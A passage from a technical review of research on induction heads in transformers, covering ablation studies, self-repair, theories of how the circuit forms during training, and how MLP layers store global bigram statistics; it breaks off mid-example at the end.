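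Freezing the attention patterns doesn't help, because removing a head still changes the neurons' activations. If you also froze the neurons, the output in the lower two rows would stay at 1 even with both heads removed, so the heads' effects through the MLP layer would be attributed to the layer itself.

The bottom row also shows that ablation can make an uninformative head look important. Suppose head a writes 1 on every text, while head b writes 1 only in the relevant contexts and 0 otherwise. The neuron's output then equals b's, so all the information comes from b. But if you zero a, the neuron never fires. Olsson and colleagues noted that removing a head may break neurons by shifting their effective bias, even if the head has no meaningful role. Replacing a's output with its average, which here is 1, would avoid the problem, but they replaced outputs with zeros.

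Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measure the discrepancy for a pair of components as the joint effect minus the two single effects, which gives 0, +1 and −1 for the three rows. Their example from GPT-2 small resembles the middle row. Given a sentence that mentions Mary and John and ends "John gave a drink to", the model can correctly answer "Mary". Three "name-mover" heads supply much of the answer. The correct name leads the other name by 2.57 logits, and removing all three heads lowers that lead by only 0.28 because eight backup heads compensate. Removing all eleven heads together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their single effects. Later attention heads can also respond to the removals, so the example doesn't show how much of the discrepancy is due to MLP layers.

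### What the ablations found

In the small attention-only models, almost all the in-context learning came from induction heads, from the start of the phase change to the end of training. Removing most of the other heads improved the in-context learning score. Olsson and colleagues attribute the improvement to tokens that a model can predict either from general knowledge or from the context. If an ablation damages the general knowledge, more is left for the context to supply, and the score improves although the model has become worse.

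They also recorded how the losses on 10,000 tokens changed over the phase change, then measured how far each ablation moved the losses along the same direction. Removing an induction head moved them in the opposite direction, as if partly undoing the phase change.

Removing induction heads also reduced in-context learning in the small models with MLP layers, but Olsson and colleagues drew a weaker conclusion from this result. Their overall grades for the evidence, based on all their arguments, are below.

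| Claim about in-context learning | Small attention-only | Small with MLP layers | Large, with MLP layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads contribute some of it | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Induction heads contribute the majority | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

The ablations show that induction heads matter in the small MLP models. Showing that they supply most of the in-context learning requires adding up single-head effects, and with MLP layers the sum can be too low or too high. "Medium, causal" may therefore be a generous rating of the evidence for these models. In discussing the ablations, the paper calls the evidence that induction heads are the primary mechanism "only suggestive", which is a better description.

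The same problem affects the four-layer MLP model, whose ablation effects were unusually spread out. Many heads may each contribute a little in that model, or a few important heads may compensate when one of them is removed. Removing one head at a time can't distinguish these cases.

Olsson and colleagues didn't ablate the large models at all, partly because of the cost. The number of heads grows roughly with the cube root of the parameter count, and testing each head takes time proportional to that count. A model ten times larger therefore costs about 21 times as much to test. (Later studies have ablated induction heads in larger models, but they face the same difficulty with adding up effects.)

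### Other heads that might form at the same time

If the phase change is the point at which a model learns to combine layers, other composed heads may form then too. Olsson and colleagues found this the most compelling alternative explanation. More than 75% of the final in-context learning appears during the phase change, but everything that formed then would have contributed to it. Above some model size, the other heads might together contribute more than the induction heads.

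Ablations can test whether other composed heads contribute much to in-context learning. In the small attention-only models, removing those heads mostly didn't reduce it. In the two-layer model, the only other candidates are heads that simply copy earlier tokens. One-layer models also have copying heads but never acquire much in-context learning, which suggests that these heads don't explain it in the two-layer model either.

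Neither argument carries over well to models with MLP layers. Two non-induction heads that feed the same neurons could be important together but look unimportant when removed one at a time, as in the middle row of the table. MLP layers also add possible mechanisms that attention-only models lack, so the list of candidates to eliminate is no longer short. Olsson and colleagues' evidence does not settle the objection for the large models.

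### Self-repair

Components after a removed head sometimes make up for its loss, which researchers call self-repair. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied self-repair in a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter language model, using 1,209 factual-recall prompts. It compared two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to a token's logit, with everything else held fixed. The total effect is how much the logit changes when you ablate the layer and let the rest of the model respond.

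When McGrath and colleagues ablated an attention layer, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect in most layers, even though later layers had lost an input they relied on. A later attention layer often contributed more than before, and late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the most likely token, lowered it less. At the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The MLP layers' share of the response grew with depth, and by layer 23 they accounted for almost all of it. The model was trained without dropout (randomly disabling parts of a network during training), so dropout can't explain the redundancy.

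Preserving the attention patterns during an ablation stops later heads from compensating by attending elsewhere, but MLP neurons can still change their output. The method therefore prevents much of the possible compensation in an attention-only model, while a major source of it remains in a model with MLP layers.

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed single heads rather than whole layers and used ordinary text. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct logit, but removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, they count the other 0.3 as self-repair. They found self-repair in many later layers across several model families, but it was incomplete and varied a lot from token to token. Sometimes removing a head improved the model's prediction.

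They split the repair into contributions from later heads, MLP layers and the final layer normalisation. In the MLP layers, much of the repair often came from a few neurons that stopped cancelling part of the head's effect. If a head adds x to a logit and a neuron responds by subtracting 0.7x, the net contribution is 0.3x. Removing the head also removes the neuron's subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. The neurons responsible varied with the text. For one head in Pythia-160M, a small public model, no neuron was among the ten largest contributors to the repair on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

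Normalisation partly offsets the removal of a head, even when no other component takes over its job. It divides the residual stream by a number proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the division shrinks the remaining contributions less. Suppose the correct token's logit is 15, the removed head supplied 0.5 of it, and the divisor falls by about 2%. The remaining 14.5 grows to 14.79, so the logit falls by only 0.21. Rushing and Nanda estimated that this effect restores about 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat the figure as a rough indication. Zeroing a head, as Olsson and colleagues did, changes the divisor most. The effect doesn't need MLP layers, so it also makes ablation results slightly less clear in attention-only models.

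Later estimates of normalisation's contribution are smaller. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026), Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues removed ten GPT-2 XL heads that retrieve the right name in the Mary and John task. The rest of the model made up for 0.97 logits of the loss. Heads that normally suppress the predicted name contributed 0.32 by suppressing it less, all other heads and MLP layers together contributed 0.51, and normalisation contributed about 0.14. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026), Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu attribute at most 4.5% of the response they examined to normalisation. They changed one or two neurons at a time on a true-or-false task, which probably disturbs the scale much less than zeroing whole heads.

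Ahmad and colleagues also dispute that self-repair involves backups switching on. They varied the strength of a neuron's signal gradually, from its normal value through zero to its reverse, and measured how later components responded. Of 81 later components, 68 responded roughly linearly, and 52 of those opposed the signal. On this view, the opposition exists before ablation, which merely lifts it. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) fits this account because it reports that layers correct earlier ones on nearly every token of an ordinary run.

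This can be reconciled with Gong and colleagues' dormant backups. Suppose a head adds 0.5 logits to an answer but also subtracts 0.5 in response to another head. It contributes nothing in the intact model and 0.5 once the other head is gone, so it looks like a backup that has switched on. If MLP layers respond linearly to heads, the effects of removing different heads still add up, and an ablation correctly measures each head's net contribution. This can fail when the response is nonlinear. Ahmad and colleagues found some nonlinearity at low doses, where changing two important neurons together moved later components by more than the sum of the separate changes.

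A model's size also affects how much it compensates for a removed head. Gupta and colleagues compared models after removing heads that directly contributed 0.5 logits. The Pythia model with 410 million parameters compensated fully, while the one with 12 billion still lost about 0.38 logits. Ablations may therefore understate a head's importance more in smaller models, although even the smallest model they compared is about ten times larger than any that Olsson and colleagues ablated.

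Induction heads may be an exception to self-repair. Rushing and Nanda mention anecdotally that neither previous-token heads nor induction heads seem to be repaired. They suggest that models may always need these heads and so keep dedicated ones. But they measured only direct effects on the logits, and an induction head in the first half of a deep model probably has much of its effect through later layers. Even if nothing repairs the loss of an induction head, a neuron may need both that head and another input, in which case removing the head would still overstate its share of the effect.

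## How the circuit forms during training, and whether the theory covers MLP layers

Training changes a model's weights in small steps, and each step should lower the loss. It isn't obvious how such steps could build an induction circuit, because neither half seems to lower the loss much without the other. A previous-token head writes information that no later head reads yet, and an induction head has nothing to match without that information. Several theories explain how training builds the circuit anyway and why it then appears so suddenly. Most of them come from attention-only models trained on synthetic data, so they apply to models with MLP layers only if those layers don't change how the circuit forms.

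### Parts that multiply

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, explain the suddenness by the way the circuit's parts multiply. Suppose that a circuit has three parts with strengths a, b and c, and that its output, the product abc, should equal 1. With a loss of ½(1 − abc)², gradient descent changes a at the rate

bc(1 − abc).

While b and c are close to zero, a barely moves, however wrong the output is. If all three start at 0.01, they take about 98 units of time to reach 0.5 and only 1.4 more to reach 0.9. The product climbs from 0.125 to 0.73 in that last short stretch. But if b and c are already 1, a changes at the rate 1 − a, so it closes half of the remaining gap every 0.69 units and there is no plateau. (Singh and colleagues' own version uses three vectors instead of three numbers, and it behaves in the same way.)

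This suggests that one part of the circuit should learn smoothly if all the others are supplied in finished form. Singh and colleagues built a tool to test this, called clamping. From the first training step, they hold chosen activations at the values a working circuit would produce while the rest of the network trains. Ablating a finished model can't test this, because it shows only what the model uses at the end of training.

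In the task, the model is given pictures of two handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then one of the characters again, whose label it has to produce. The labels change at random between sequences, so the model has to get the answer from the context. The model has two attention layers and no MLP layers. It first learned to guess between the two labels in the context, which gives 50% accuracy. Its accuracy stayed there for a long time, then jumped to 99.99%.

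For the clamping experiments, they kept a single second-layer head.

| Parts supplied in finished form | How the loss fell |
|---|---|
| None | A plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 iterations |
| First-layer attention to the previous token | Much the same |
| The whole previous-token head | A plateau, then a sharper drop lasting about 75,000 iterations |
| Copying of the label to the output | A short plateau, then a drop lasting about 50,000 iterations |
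| The previous-token head and copying | Close to a smooth fall |
| The previous-token head and matching | A smooth fall with no plateau |

Singh and colleagues conclude that three parts interact to produce the phase change: the previous-token head, the matching of queries to keys, and the copying of the attended label to the output. Earlier work focused on matching and often assumed copying was easy to learn.

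Matching and copying also depend on different features of the data. Adding more kinds of character to the training set made only matching slower to learn, while adding more possible labels slowed only copying. Either change delayed the whole circuit. Singh and colleagues suggest that a larger vocabulary could delay induction heads in language models by making copying harder.

When trained with only one of its eight second-layer heads, the model still solved the task, whichever head was kept, but it took longer than with all eight. In the finished eight-head model, the strongest head alone reached about 98% accuracy, and so did the other seven together without it. Attention-only models can therefore be quite redundant too, so if a full language model still performs well after a head is removed, its MLP layers aren't necessarily the reason.

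Singh and colleagues studied only models without MLP layers. Their argument about products should hold for any circuit whose parts multiply, including one that passes through an MLP layer. But an MLP layer could add another part for the model to learn, or let the model bypass a part it learns slowly, so the number of parts and how fast the model learns each one might differ.

### The output matrix comes first

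The product model treats the three parts alike, so it can't explain which forms first. *Birth of a Transformer* (Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues, 2023) found that the part nearest the output forms first and the part nearest the input forms last.

Their data are sequences drawn from 65 characters, most of which follow one another as often as they do in Shakespeare's plays. In each sequence, a few "trigger" characters are always followed by an output character chosen at random for that sequence. For example, "a" might always lead to "b" and "t" to "s" in one sequence, with different pairs in the next. The first time a trigger appears, the model can only guess what comes next. After that, an induction head can predict it with certainty.

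To follow the learning closely, Bietti and colleagues simplified a two-layer transformer so that they trained only three attention matrices. They froze the embeddings and several other matrices at random values and fixed the query matrices so that each layer's key matrix alone determines where that layer attends. They treated each trainable matrix as an associative memory, which stores pairs of vectors (u, v) as a sum of products v uᵀ. Multiplying the matrix by a stored u returns approximately the paired v, because high-dimensional random vectors are nearly orthogonal.

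Write p_t for the vector of position t, e_k for the embedding of token k, and o_k for the output vector that raises k's logit. Let e′_k be the form in which the first head passes on token k, and e″_k the form in which the second head does. The induction circuit then needs these memories:

- first-layer keys: W_K¹ = Σ_t p_t p_(t−1)ᵀ, so each position attends to the one before
- second-layer keys: W_K² = Σ_k e_k (e′_k)ᵀ, so token k attends to positions where the first head wrote k
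- second-layer output: W_O² = Σ_k o_k (e″_k)ᵀ, so an attended token raises its own logit.

To find the order of learning, they froze some of these matrices for the first 300 iterations. They trained only on the predictable output characters and removed the linear layer that stands in for an MLP layer in their simplified model. With W_O² frozen, neither key matrix learned anything, but W_O² learned the correct pairs even when trained alone. The second-layer keys were easier to learn before the first-layer keys than after.

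This order follows from how the untrained heads behave. At the start, attention is almost uniform, so the second head outputs an average of everything in the context. The correct character always appears in that context, while any other character may not, so over many sequences the correct one is slightly over-represented in the average. This is enough for W_O² to learn to raise the logits of attended tokens. The predictions are still poor, but attending to the right position now lowers the loss, so the second-layer keys begin to learn. Once they match even weakly, attending to the previous token in the first layer also lowers the loss. Bietti and colleagues proved that, in an idealised setting, one gradient step on each matrix in this order is enough to build the circuit.

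Each half of the circuit has some use on its own, because untrained attention already carries a weak version of the signal that each half needs from the other.

The first-layer keys learned to link each position to its predecessor much faster for the first 64 positions than for later ones. Triggers usually first appear early in a sequence, and the induction head needs to find only one earlier occurrence, so most of the gradient comes from early positions. The circuit took longer to form when the triggers were few, were rare characters, or varied from sequence to sequence.

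In a preliminary experiment, Bietti and colleagues trained an ordinary two-layer transformer with MLP layers on the same data, and it learned an induction head. It predicted repeated outputs with over 99% accuracy when the triggers were fixed and 95% when they varied, compared with about 55% for a one-layer model. In an appendix, they put a real MLP layer after the second attention layer, added layer normalisation and trained every parameter. The number of stored pairs each matrix got right changed during training much as it had in the simplified model.

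These runs suggest that the same memories form in richer models, but they are a weak test of the order of learning. The MLP layer in the appendix comes after both attention layers, so it can't change the induction head's keys. The preliminary model was an ordinary transformer, but its individual matrices weren't examined during training. The freezing experiments, which are the best evidence for the order, had no MLP layer. Another run, with four heads per layer, shows why the order is hard to check in larger models. One first-layer head did most of the previous-token attention, but several second-layer heads shared the induction, so there wasn't a single matrix for each memory.

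### Simpler statistics before pairs

A trigger has only one possible output within a sequence. In ordinary text, different tokens can follow the same token, and a model predicts better if it estimates how often each one does. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, studied this with Markov chains, in which the probability of each token depends only on the token before it. Every sequence comes from a different random chain, so the model must estimate the probabilities from the context.

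In the sequence A B A C A B A, the first three A's are followed by B, C and B, so a statistical induction head gives B a probability of 2/3 and C a probability of 1/3 as the next token. A model that only counts single tokens gives A the highest probability, 4/7, even though A has never followed A.

Edelman and colleagues found that transformers go through three strategies in turn. At first they give every token the same probability. They then learn to use the frequencies of single tokens in the context, and later they switch rapidly to the frequencies of token pairs. Edelman and colleagues also found evidence that the single-token solution may delay the pair-based one.

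The same stages appear in transformers with MLP layers. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained a two-layer transformer with an MLP layer after each attention layer on Markov chains with ten possible tokens. When the training data came from enough different chains, the loss settled near the level expected from predicting with single-token frequencies, then dropped abruptly to the level expected from using pair frequencies. The models that made this drop had the attention patterns of an induction circuit. With fewer chains, the model memorised them through another circuit.

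However, the induction head's queries, keys and values unexpectedly came mainly from the first MLP layer, not directly from the embeddings and the previous-token head. Gibson and colleagues found this by replacing the signal on one connection at a time with its average over many sequences and measuring how much the predictions changed. An induction head doesn't need this extra step, and they suggest that the MLP layer may clean up or re-encode the pair of tokens before it reaches the second attention layer.

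Models with and without MLP layers can therefore share the same training stages and attention patterns while their heads connect differently. This difference matters for the theories of when the circuit forms, because they describe the direct connection between heads.

### How long the plateau lasts

Muşat and colleagues calculated how long the plateau lasts for their label-recall task, where each sequence has N item-label pairs followed by one of the items. The model again has two attention layers and no MLP layers, but here each layer appends its output to the residual stream instead of adding it, so different signals never overlap. All weights start at zero, each training step uses the average gradient over all possible data, and no direction in the data is special.

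Under these assumptions they proved that training moves the weights in only 19 independent directions, however large the model is. A model with 64-dimensional items and labels, for example, has about 115,000 parameters. In practice only three of the 19 directions grew large, one for each part of the circuit: α for the first layer's attention to the preceding item, β for the second layer's matching, and γ for sending the attended label to the output.

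When they allowed only α, β and γ to change, the circuit formed in nearly the same way, and slightly sooner. The three emerged in the order γ, β, α, again from the output backwards. To calculate the timing, they assumed that all the vectors are at right angles to each other and that the final item always matches the last pair. They then proved that γ emerges after a time proportional to N, and β and α each after a time proportional to N².

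A rough calculation shows where N² comes from. Before training, both heads attend uniformly over about 2N positions. At the last label's position, the first head's output is an average in which the matching item has weight about 1/(2N). A small β therefore raises the attention score there by β/(2N). That position starts with about 1/(2N) of the second head's attention, so its share rises by only β/(4N²). The benefit of increasing β is of order 1/N², so β takes time of order N² to become large. After that, the gradient on α is strong, and the first layer develops soon after.

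Gibson and colleagues derived a different rule for Markov chains. They started from their transformer with two MLP layers and reduced it to a model they could analyse:

- They replaced the learned embeddings with fixed ones and kept each layer's output in a separate part of the residual stream. On that assumption the first MLP layer is redundant, so they removed it.
- They replaced the second MLP layer with a weighted average of four predictions, one for each path that a token can take through the two attention layers.
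- They replaced rotary position encoding, which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, with a learned bias for each distance between tokens.
- Since the ten tokens are statistically interchangeable, they reduced each remaining matrix to a single number.

This leaves an attention-only model with eight parameters, plus the position biases. One is for matching in the first layer and four are for matching in the second. The other three are enough to set the weights of the four paths because those weights must add up to 1.

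During training, two variables do most of the work. One is a position bias, δ, which is the extra score that the first layer gives to the previous token. The other is β, one of the second layer's four numbers, which plays the same role as Muşat and colleagues' β. The second layer's score for position j is

β × (the share of first-layer attention at j that falls on copies of the current token).

When δ and β are both large, the model is a statistical induction head. On the plateau they are both zero, and the model predicts from single-token frequencies.

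Gibson and colleagues calculated the loss near the plateau and found two small biases that push both β and δ upwards, towards the induction head. A simpler averaging argument misses these biases and suggests that the loss depends only on the product βδ. Making both variables negative would then help as much as making both positive, and training would not favour the induction head.

The bias on δ exists because, averaged over random chains, the next token is slightly more likely than usual to match the token before the current one. Attending to the previous token therefore helps a little straight away, through a path that the finished circuit doesn't use. The bias on β comes from tokens that often follow the current one. Wherever such a token appears in the context, the current token is more likely than usual to be just before it, so the first layer's average at that position contains slightly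 more of the current token. Attending there therefore helps the prediction.

Near the plateau, the two variables grow at the rates

dβ/dt ≈ I H_N / (3N) and dδ/dt ≈ F / (3N),

where N is the length of the sequence, and H_N = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N is close to log N + 0.58. The constants I and F depend on the chains. For ten tokens F is about 0.08, and if the tokens are about equally common, I comes to about 0.08 too. At N = 1,024, H_N is about 7.5, so β grows roughly seven or eight times as fast as δ.

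The two variables grow slowly and steadily until they reach a size of about 1, and then the loss drops sharply. This happens because softmax turns steady growth in a score into exponential growth in relative attention. At the 100th position, the previous token gets 2.7% of the first layer's attention when δ is 1, 17% when δ is 3 and 60% when δ is 5. A larger δ also makes β more useful, and vice versa. Since β grows faster and triggers the final drop, the plateau lasts for a time on the order of N/log N.

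To test the explanation, Gibson and colleagues redrew the second-to-last token of each sequence at random, which removes the bias on δ but leaves almost all of the bias on β. The theory predicts that β should still grow in proportion to time, while δ should grow only with the square of time, because it now depends on β. Both predictions held in the reduced model.

### Why the two rules differ

Quadrupling the context from 256 to 1,024 makes the plateau 16 times longer under Muşat and colleagues' rule, but only 3.2 times longer under Gibson and colleagues' rule. (One rule counts pairs and the other counts tokens, but this doesn't affect the ratios.) Both theories describe attention-only models with the same basic circuit, so the difference must come mainly from the data.

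Most of the difference between the label task and the Markov chain comes from the number of matches. In the label task, the final item appears only once among the N pairs, so a longer context adds distractors but no matches. In a Markov chain with a ten-token vocabulary, the current token keeps recurring, so a context four times longer contains about four times as many matches. Each match contributes a weak signal, and these signals add up, which accounts for a factor of N.

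The remaining factor of log N comes from the positions of the matches. At position i, an untrained first layer averages over i tokens, so the previous token makes up 1/i of its output. Early matches therefore give the strongest signals, and the sum of 1/i over the sequence grows like log N. In Muşat and colleagues' proof, the matching pair is at the end, where the signal is weakest. If the final item were equally likely to match any pair, the same rough calculation would give N²/log N.

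The two theories are therefore compatible, but neither gives a general rule for text, because some words recur throughout a passage, like the tokens of a small Markov chain, while a rare name may appear only twice. A general rule would also have to account for Singh and colleagues' finding that the number of different items and labels affects when the circuit forms, even when context length is fixed.

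### What happens in more realistic models

Muşat and colleagues didn't put the MLP layers back. Gibson and colleagues tested their N/log N rule on a more standard two-layer transformer with the first MLP layer removed, and it held. In further runs, they restored learned embeddings, the query, key and value matrices, and a nonlinear network at the end, again with no MLP layer between the two attention layers. They varied the optimiser, the position encoding and whether the loss counted every token or only the last.

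| Position encoding | Optimiser | Loss counts | Effect of context length on formation time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A learned bias for each distance | SGD | Last token | N/log N, as predicted |
| A learned bias for each distance | SGD | Every token | N/(log N)², as predicted |
| A learned bias for each distance | AdamW | Last token | Still varies with N |
| A learned bias for each distance | AdamW | Every token | Roughly none |
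| Rotary | AdamW | Either | The prediction fails |

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) changes a weight in proportion to its gradient, so learning slows when a longer context shrinks the gradient. AdamW divides each gradient by its typical recent size. If a longer context shrinks all of a weight's gradients by the same factor, that factor cancels out and the learning speed stays the same. Gibson and colleagues think the dependence on context length remained in one of the AdamW settings because small batches made the gradients noisy. Rotary encoding causes a different problem because it builds position into the same queries and keys that represent the tokens' identities, so there is no separate position bias like the theory's δ.

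The size of the starting weights also matters. When they were large, β grew much faster than in the theory's basic case, and δ grew roughly with the square of time even on unaltered data. When they were small, neither variable followed the predicted growth laws.

These limits also apply to the model the theory was meant to explain. Gibson and colleagues trained their full transformer, with both MLP layers, using AdamW and rotary encoding. The theory gives a plausible reason for the abrupt drop in that model, but it can't reliably predict when the drop happens.

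Full language models don't follow either rule. In Aoyama and colleagues' formula, which they fitted to models with MLP layers, making the context four times longer multiplies the number of training tokens before induction heads emerge by about 1.7. Each training step then contains four times as many tokens, so the number of steps falls to about 0.42 of its previous value, whereas both theories predict more steps. But this comparison can't show that MLP layers cause the difference, because longer contexts in natural text also contain more repetition and more tokens to predict.

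The theories therefore cover MLP layers that come after the circuit better than one in the middle of it. An MLP layer between the attention layers could lengthen the plateau, because the model would have another part to learn before the match works. It could also shorten the plateau by making the faint early signal easier to read. *Unveiling Induction Heads*, by Chen, Sheen and colleagues, examines more broadly what a transformer's other components contribute to in-context learning, using a model with two attention layers that learns Markov chains in which each token depends on several earlier ones.

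A fairly small experiment would help show whether the theory covers MLP layers for the basic circuit. Gibson and colleagues' rule holds for training with SGD and a learned bias for each distance, so they could repeat those runs at several context lengths with the first MLP layer included. If the plateau still grew like N/log N, the layer would probably not affect how formation time depends on context length, even though the trained circuit passes through it.

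## How MLP layers take over global statistics

Long before a language model can do induction, it learns which tokens usually follow which. These global bigram statistics come from the whole training set, so they favour "the" after "to" regardless of the current text. Models with and without MLP layers both need these statistics but can store them in different places. If an MLP layer stores them, the attention heads have less to store and can specialise in patterns specific to the current text.

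### Where attention-only models keep them

In an attention-only transformer, the direct path gives each current token a fixed set of logits through the table W_U W_E. A head that attends to its own position adds a similar table, W_U W_OV W_E, so value and output matrices can also hold some of the global statistics. These weights serve other purposes too, because every query and key depends on the embeddings and an induction head's W_OV has to copy whatever token the head attends to.

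These tables also have limited rank. In Olsson and colleagues' small models, the direct path's table has over 4 billion entries, but its rank is at most 768, the width of the residual stream. A single head's table has rank at most 64.

MLP layers don't remove the limit that the width of the residual stream places on a transformer's predictions. Dana, Pydi and Chevaleyre (2025), in *Memorization in Attention-only Transformers*, point out that every transformer ends by multiplying one vector by the unembedding matrix. If the residual stream is much narrower than the vocabulary, no number of layers lets the model reproduce every possible set of next-token probabilities exactly. An MLP layer therefore adds a separate place to store the bigram table but doesn't raise the table's maximum rank.

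### A matrix of log probabilities

Bietti and colleagues put a single linear layer after the second attention layer of their simplified transformer, where an MLP layer would normally go. With the embeddings frozen, the direct path couldn't learn anything. They then wrote down a matrix that would make the linear layer predict global bigrams:

W_F = Σ_i Σ_j log π(j|i) o_j e_iᵀ.

Here π(j|i) is the global probability that token j follows token i, and e_i and o_j are the same embedding and output vectors as in the induction circuit's memories. If the current token is i, multiplying W_F by e_i picks out the terms for i, so each token j gets the logit log π(j|i). Softmax turns these logits back into the probabilities π(j|i).

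When all the trainable matrices were updated together, the predictions from W_F alone quickly approached the true bigram probabilities, while the induction circuit took much longer to develop. W_F receives the current token's embedding at full strength from the first training step, whereas the untrained heads deliver an average of the context. Once W_F predicts the ordinary pairs, most of the remaining reducible loss comes from the trigger characters, whose successors change from sequence to sequence.

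### Adding the two predictions together

The model must then combine the global prediction with the induction head's. Wang and Sato (2025), in *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head*, worked out the result for a transformer whose weights they set by hand. Its MLP layer has one neuron per vocabulary token, which fires when that token is the current one and writes the log probabilities of its successors. If the attention is sharp enough, the logit of token v after the current token q is approximately

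log π(v|q) + τ × (the share of q's earlier occurrences that v followed),

where τ is the strength of the induction head's output. Suppose that "the" follows q half the time in the training data and a certain name follows it 0.5% of the time. The name starts 4.6 logits behind. If it has followed q every time in the present context, it wins only if τ is above 4.6.

Wang and Sato tested the formula on a two-layer transformer trained on pairs of capitals and countries. In 1,000 prompts, they repeatedly paired a capital with two words that the model had not learned to associate with it. The model usually chose the word that had followed the capital more often, and its preference switched when the counts were about equal. It answered from global knowledge more often at equal counts, as the formula predicts, because each word then gets only half of the boost. But it also did so when one word accounted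 for nearly all the occurrences, where the formula predicts the fewest such answers.

A fixed boost isn't the best rule for Bietti and colleagues' data either. When the triggers vary between sequences, a repeated character may or may not be a trigger, and its earlier successor is evidence about which. Suppose 5% of repeated characters are triggers, and a trigger's output is equally likely to be any of the 65 characters. If the earlier successor globally follows the character 1% of the time, the chance that the character is a trigger rises to about 7.5%. If it follows half the time, the chance falls to about 0.2%. The ideal predictor would multiply the odds of the rare successor by about 9 and leave those of the common one almost unchanged, but a constant τ multiplies both by the same factor.

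An MLP layer that reads both the current token and the induction head's output could make this distinction. Bietti and colleagues observed such behaviour in their model, which tended to follow the induction head when the retrieved character was globally unlikely, and the global statistics when the two roughly agreed.

Later in training, W_F and the induction head's output matrix both drifted slightly from their ideal forms. Bietti and colleagues suggest that W_F was starting to use the induction head's output, which reaches it through the residual stream, to separate triggers from ordinary repeats. This would blur the division between the two components.

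### A recall task with a noise token

Chen, Bruna and Bietti (2024), in *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning*, made a single prediction depend on both kinds of knowledge. They added a noise token, the same in every sequence, to the trigger-and-output data. After each trigger, the correct output for that sequence appears with probability 1 − α and the noise token with probability α. The sequence ends with the trigger, and the model has to predict the next token. The noise token is like "the" after "to", while the correct output is like a name that only the context can supply.

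Chen and colleagues set α to 0.5 and trained a two-layer transformer on sequences of 256 characters, with a ReLU MLP layer after each attention layer and frozen embeddings. Within about five training steps, the model gave the noise token a probability close to 1. As the induction head formed, this probability fell to about 0.5, the correct value. They then removed the second MLP layer from the trained model, and it gave the correct output a probability of about 0.98.

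The trained model relied on the second MLP layer for the noise, although the task does not require this division of work. A statistical induction head could learn from the context alone that the noise token follows the trigger about half the time.

Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with other designs, and the noise did not always end up in the last layer.

| First MLP layer | Second MLP layer | Effect of editing the trained model |
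|---|---|---|
| ReLU | ReLU | Removing the second gives the correct output; removing the first gives mostly noise |
| ReLU | Linear | Removing either helps, and removing the first helps more |
| Linear | ReLU | Removing the second helps; removing the first gives more noise |
| None | None | Keeping 12 of 256 dimensions of the first attention layer's output matrix helps a little; keeping 2 ruins the model |

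When only one of the two layers was nonlinear, removing that layer helped most. The design with two ReLU layers failed when the first was removed, which suggests that the induction circuit had come to depend on that layer. Gibson and colleagues found a similar dependence in their Markov-chain model, where the induction head read mainly from the first MLP layer.

### Why the MLP layer learns the noise first

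To explain the order of learning, Chen and colleagues analysed a smaller model with one attention layer and one linear layer side by side. Each position's input already includes the previous token, so the model doesn't need a previous-token head. All trainable weights start at zero, so the model initially gives each of the N + 1 tokens the same probability.

In their Theorem 1, they calculated how far one gradient step puts the noise token ahead of its nearest rival. With a learning rate of 1, the lead is about

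- α from the linear layer
- α/N from the attention layer.

The linear layer receives the trigger at full strength in every training sequence, so every noisy example strengthens the same association, from the trigger to the noise token. The value matrix receives an average of the whole context, in which each token has a share of only about 1/N, so its signal is spread over many associations. With 65 characters and α = 0.5, the lead is 0.5 for the linear layer and about 0.008 for the value matrix.

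The value matrix's weaker signal is also harder to separate from chance variation. The number of sequences needed grows in proportion to N for the value matrix, but only with the logarithm of N for the linear layer. The value matrix could catch up with enough data and a learning rate about N times higher, but by then the linear layer has usually learned the noise.

This argument depends on the current token arriving at full strength, which isn't unique to MLP layers. The direct path in an ordinary attention-only model also receives it at full strength, and because the embeddings are trainable, that path should learn the noise early too. Chen and colleagues froze the embeddings, so only the MLP layers and the attention matrices could learn it. Their theorem explains why attention heads need not store global bigrams when another component can, but the difference between models with MLP layers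 and ordinary attention-only models is probably smaller than in their experiment.

### Why the heads then avoid the noise

Half of the positions just after earlier triggers hold the noise token. A textbook induction head would divide its attention between the noise and the correct output, since both come after the trigger. In the trained model, the second-layer head attended only to the correct outputs. Chen and colleagues also trained a model without noise, and its head attended to every token after a trigger. When they fine-tuned this model on noisy data, the head stopped attending to the noise.

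Once the linear layer predicts the noise at the right rate, attending to a noise token can only raise a probability that is already correct, while attending to the correct output still lowers the loss. In Theorem 2, Chen and colleagues proved for the smaller model that, with unlimited data, one further gradient step makes attention favour positions after a trigger and, among those, correct outputs over noise. After that step, the attention scores for correct outputs and noise differ only by order 1/N⁴, so more training has to amplify the difference.

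The resulting head differs from the textbook circuit, in which B's identity has almost no effect on where the head attends. Its attention score for a position rises if the position comes after the trigger and falls if the position holds the noise token. Such a head could still pass the test on random tokens but look less like an induction head on ordinary text, where common words often follow the current token.

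The theory is less certain for common words. In a separate calculation for early training, Chen and colleagues found that heads come to attend less to the noise because it appears less often in the context than other tokens. They note that the result would reverse if the noise were more frequent. "The" is one of the most frequent tokens in English, so this calculation doesn't explain why a head would attend less to it.

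### Storing the noise without MLP layers

If there is no MLP layer and the embeddings are frozen, the attention matrices must hold both kinds of knowledge. Chen and colleagues studied this case with a single matrix. They assumed that the attention has already found the correct output, and that the matrix must assign probability 1 − α to that output and α to the noise.

An example with two possible outputs shows how one matrix can do both. Suppose that α is 0.3 and the correct output is token 1. The logits split into a part that is the same for both inputs and a part that tells them apart:

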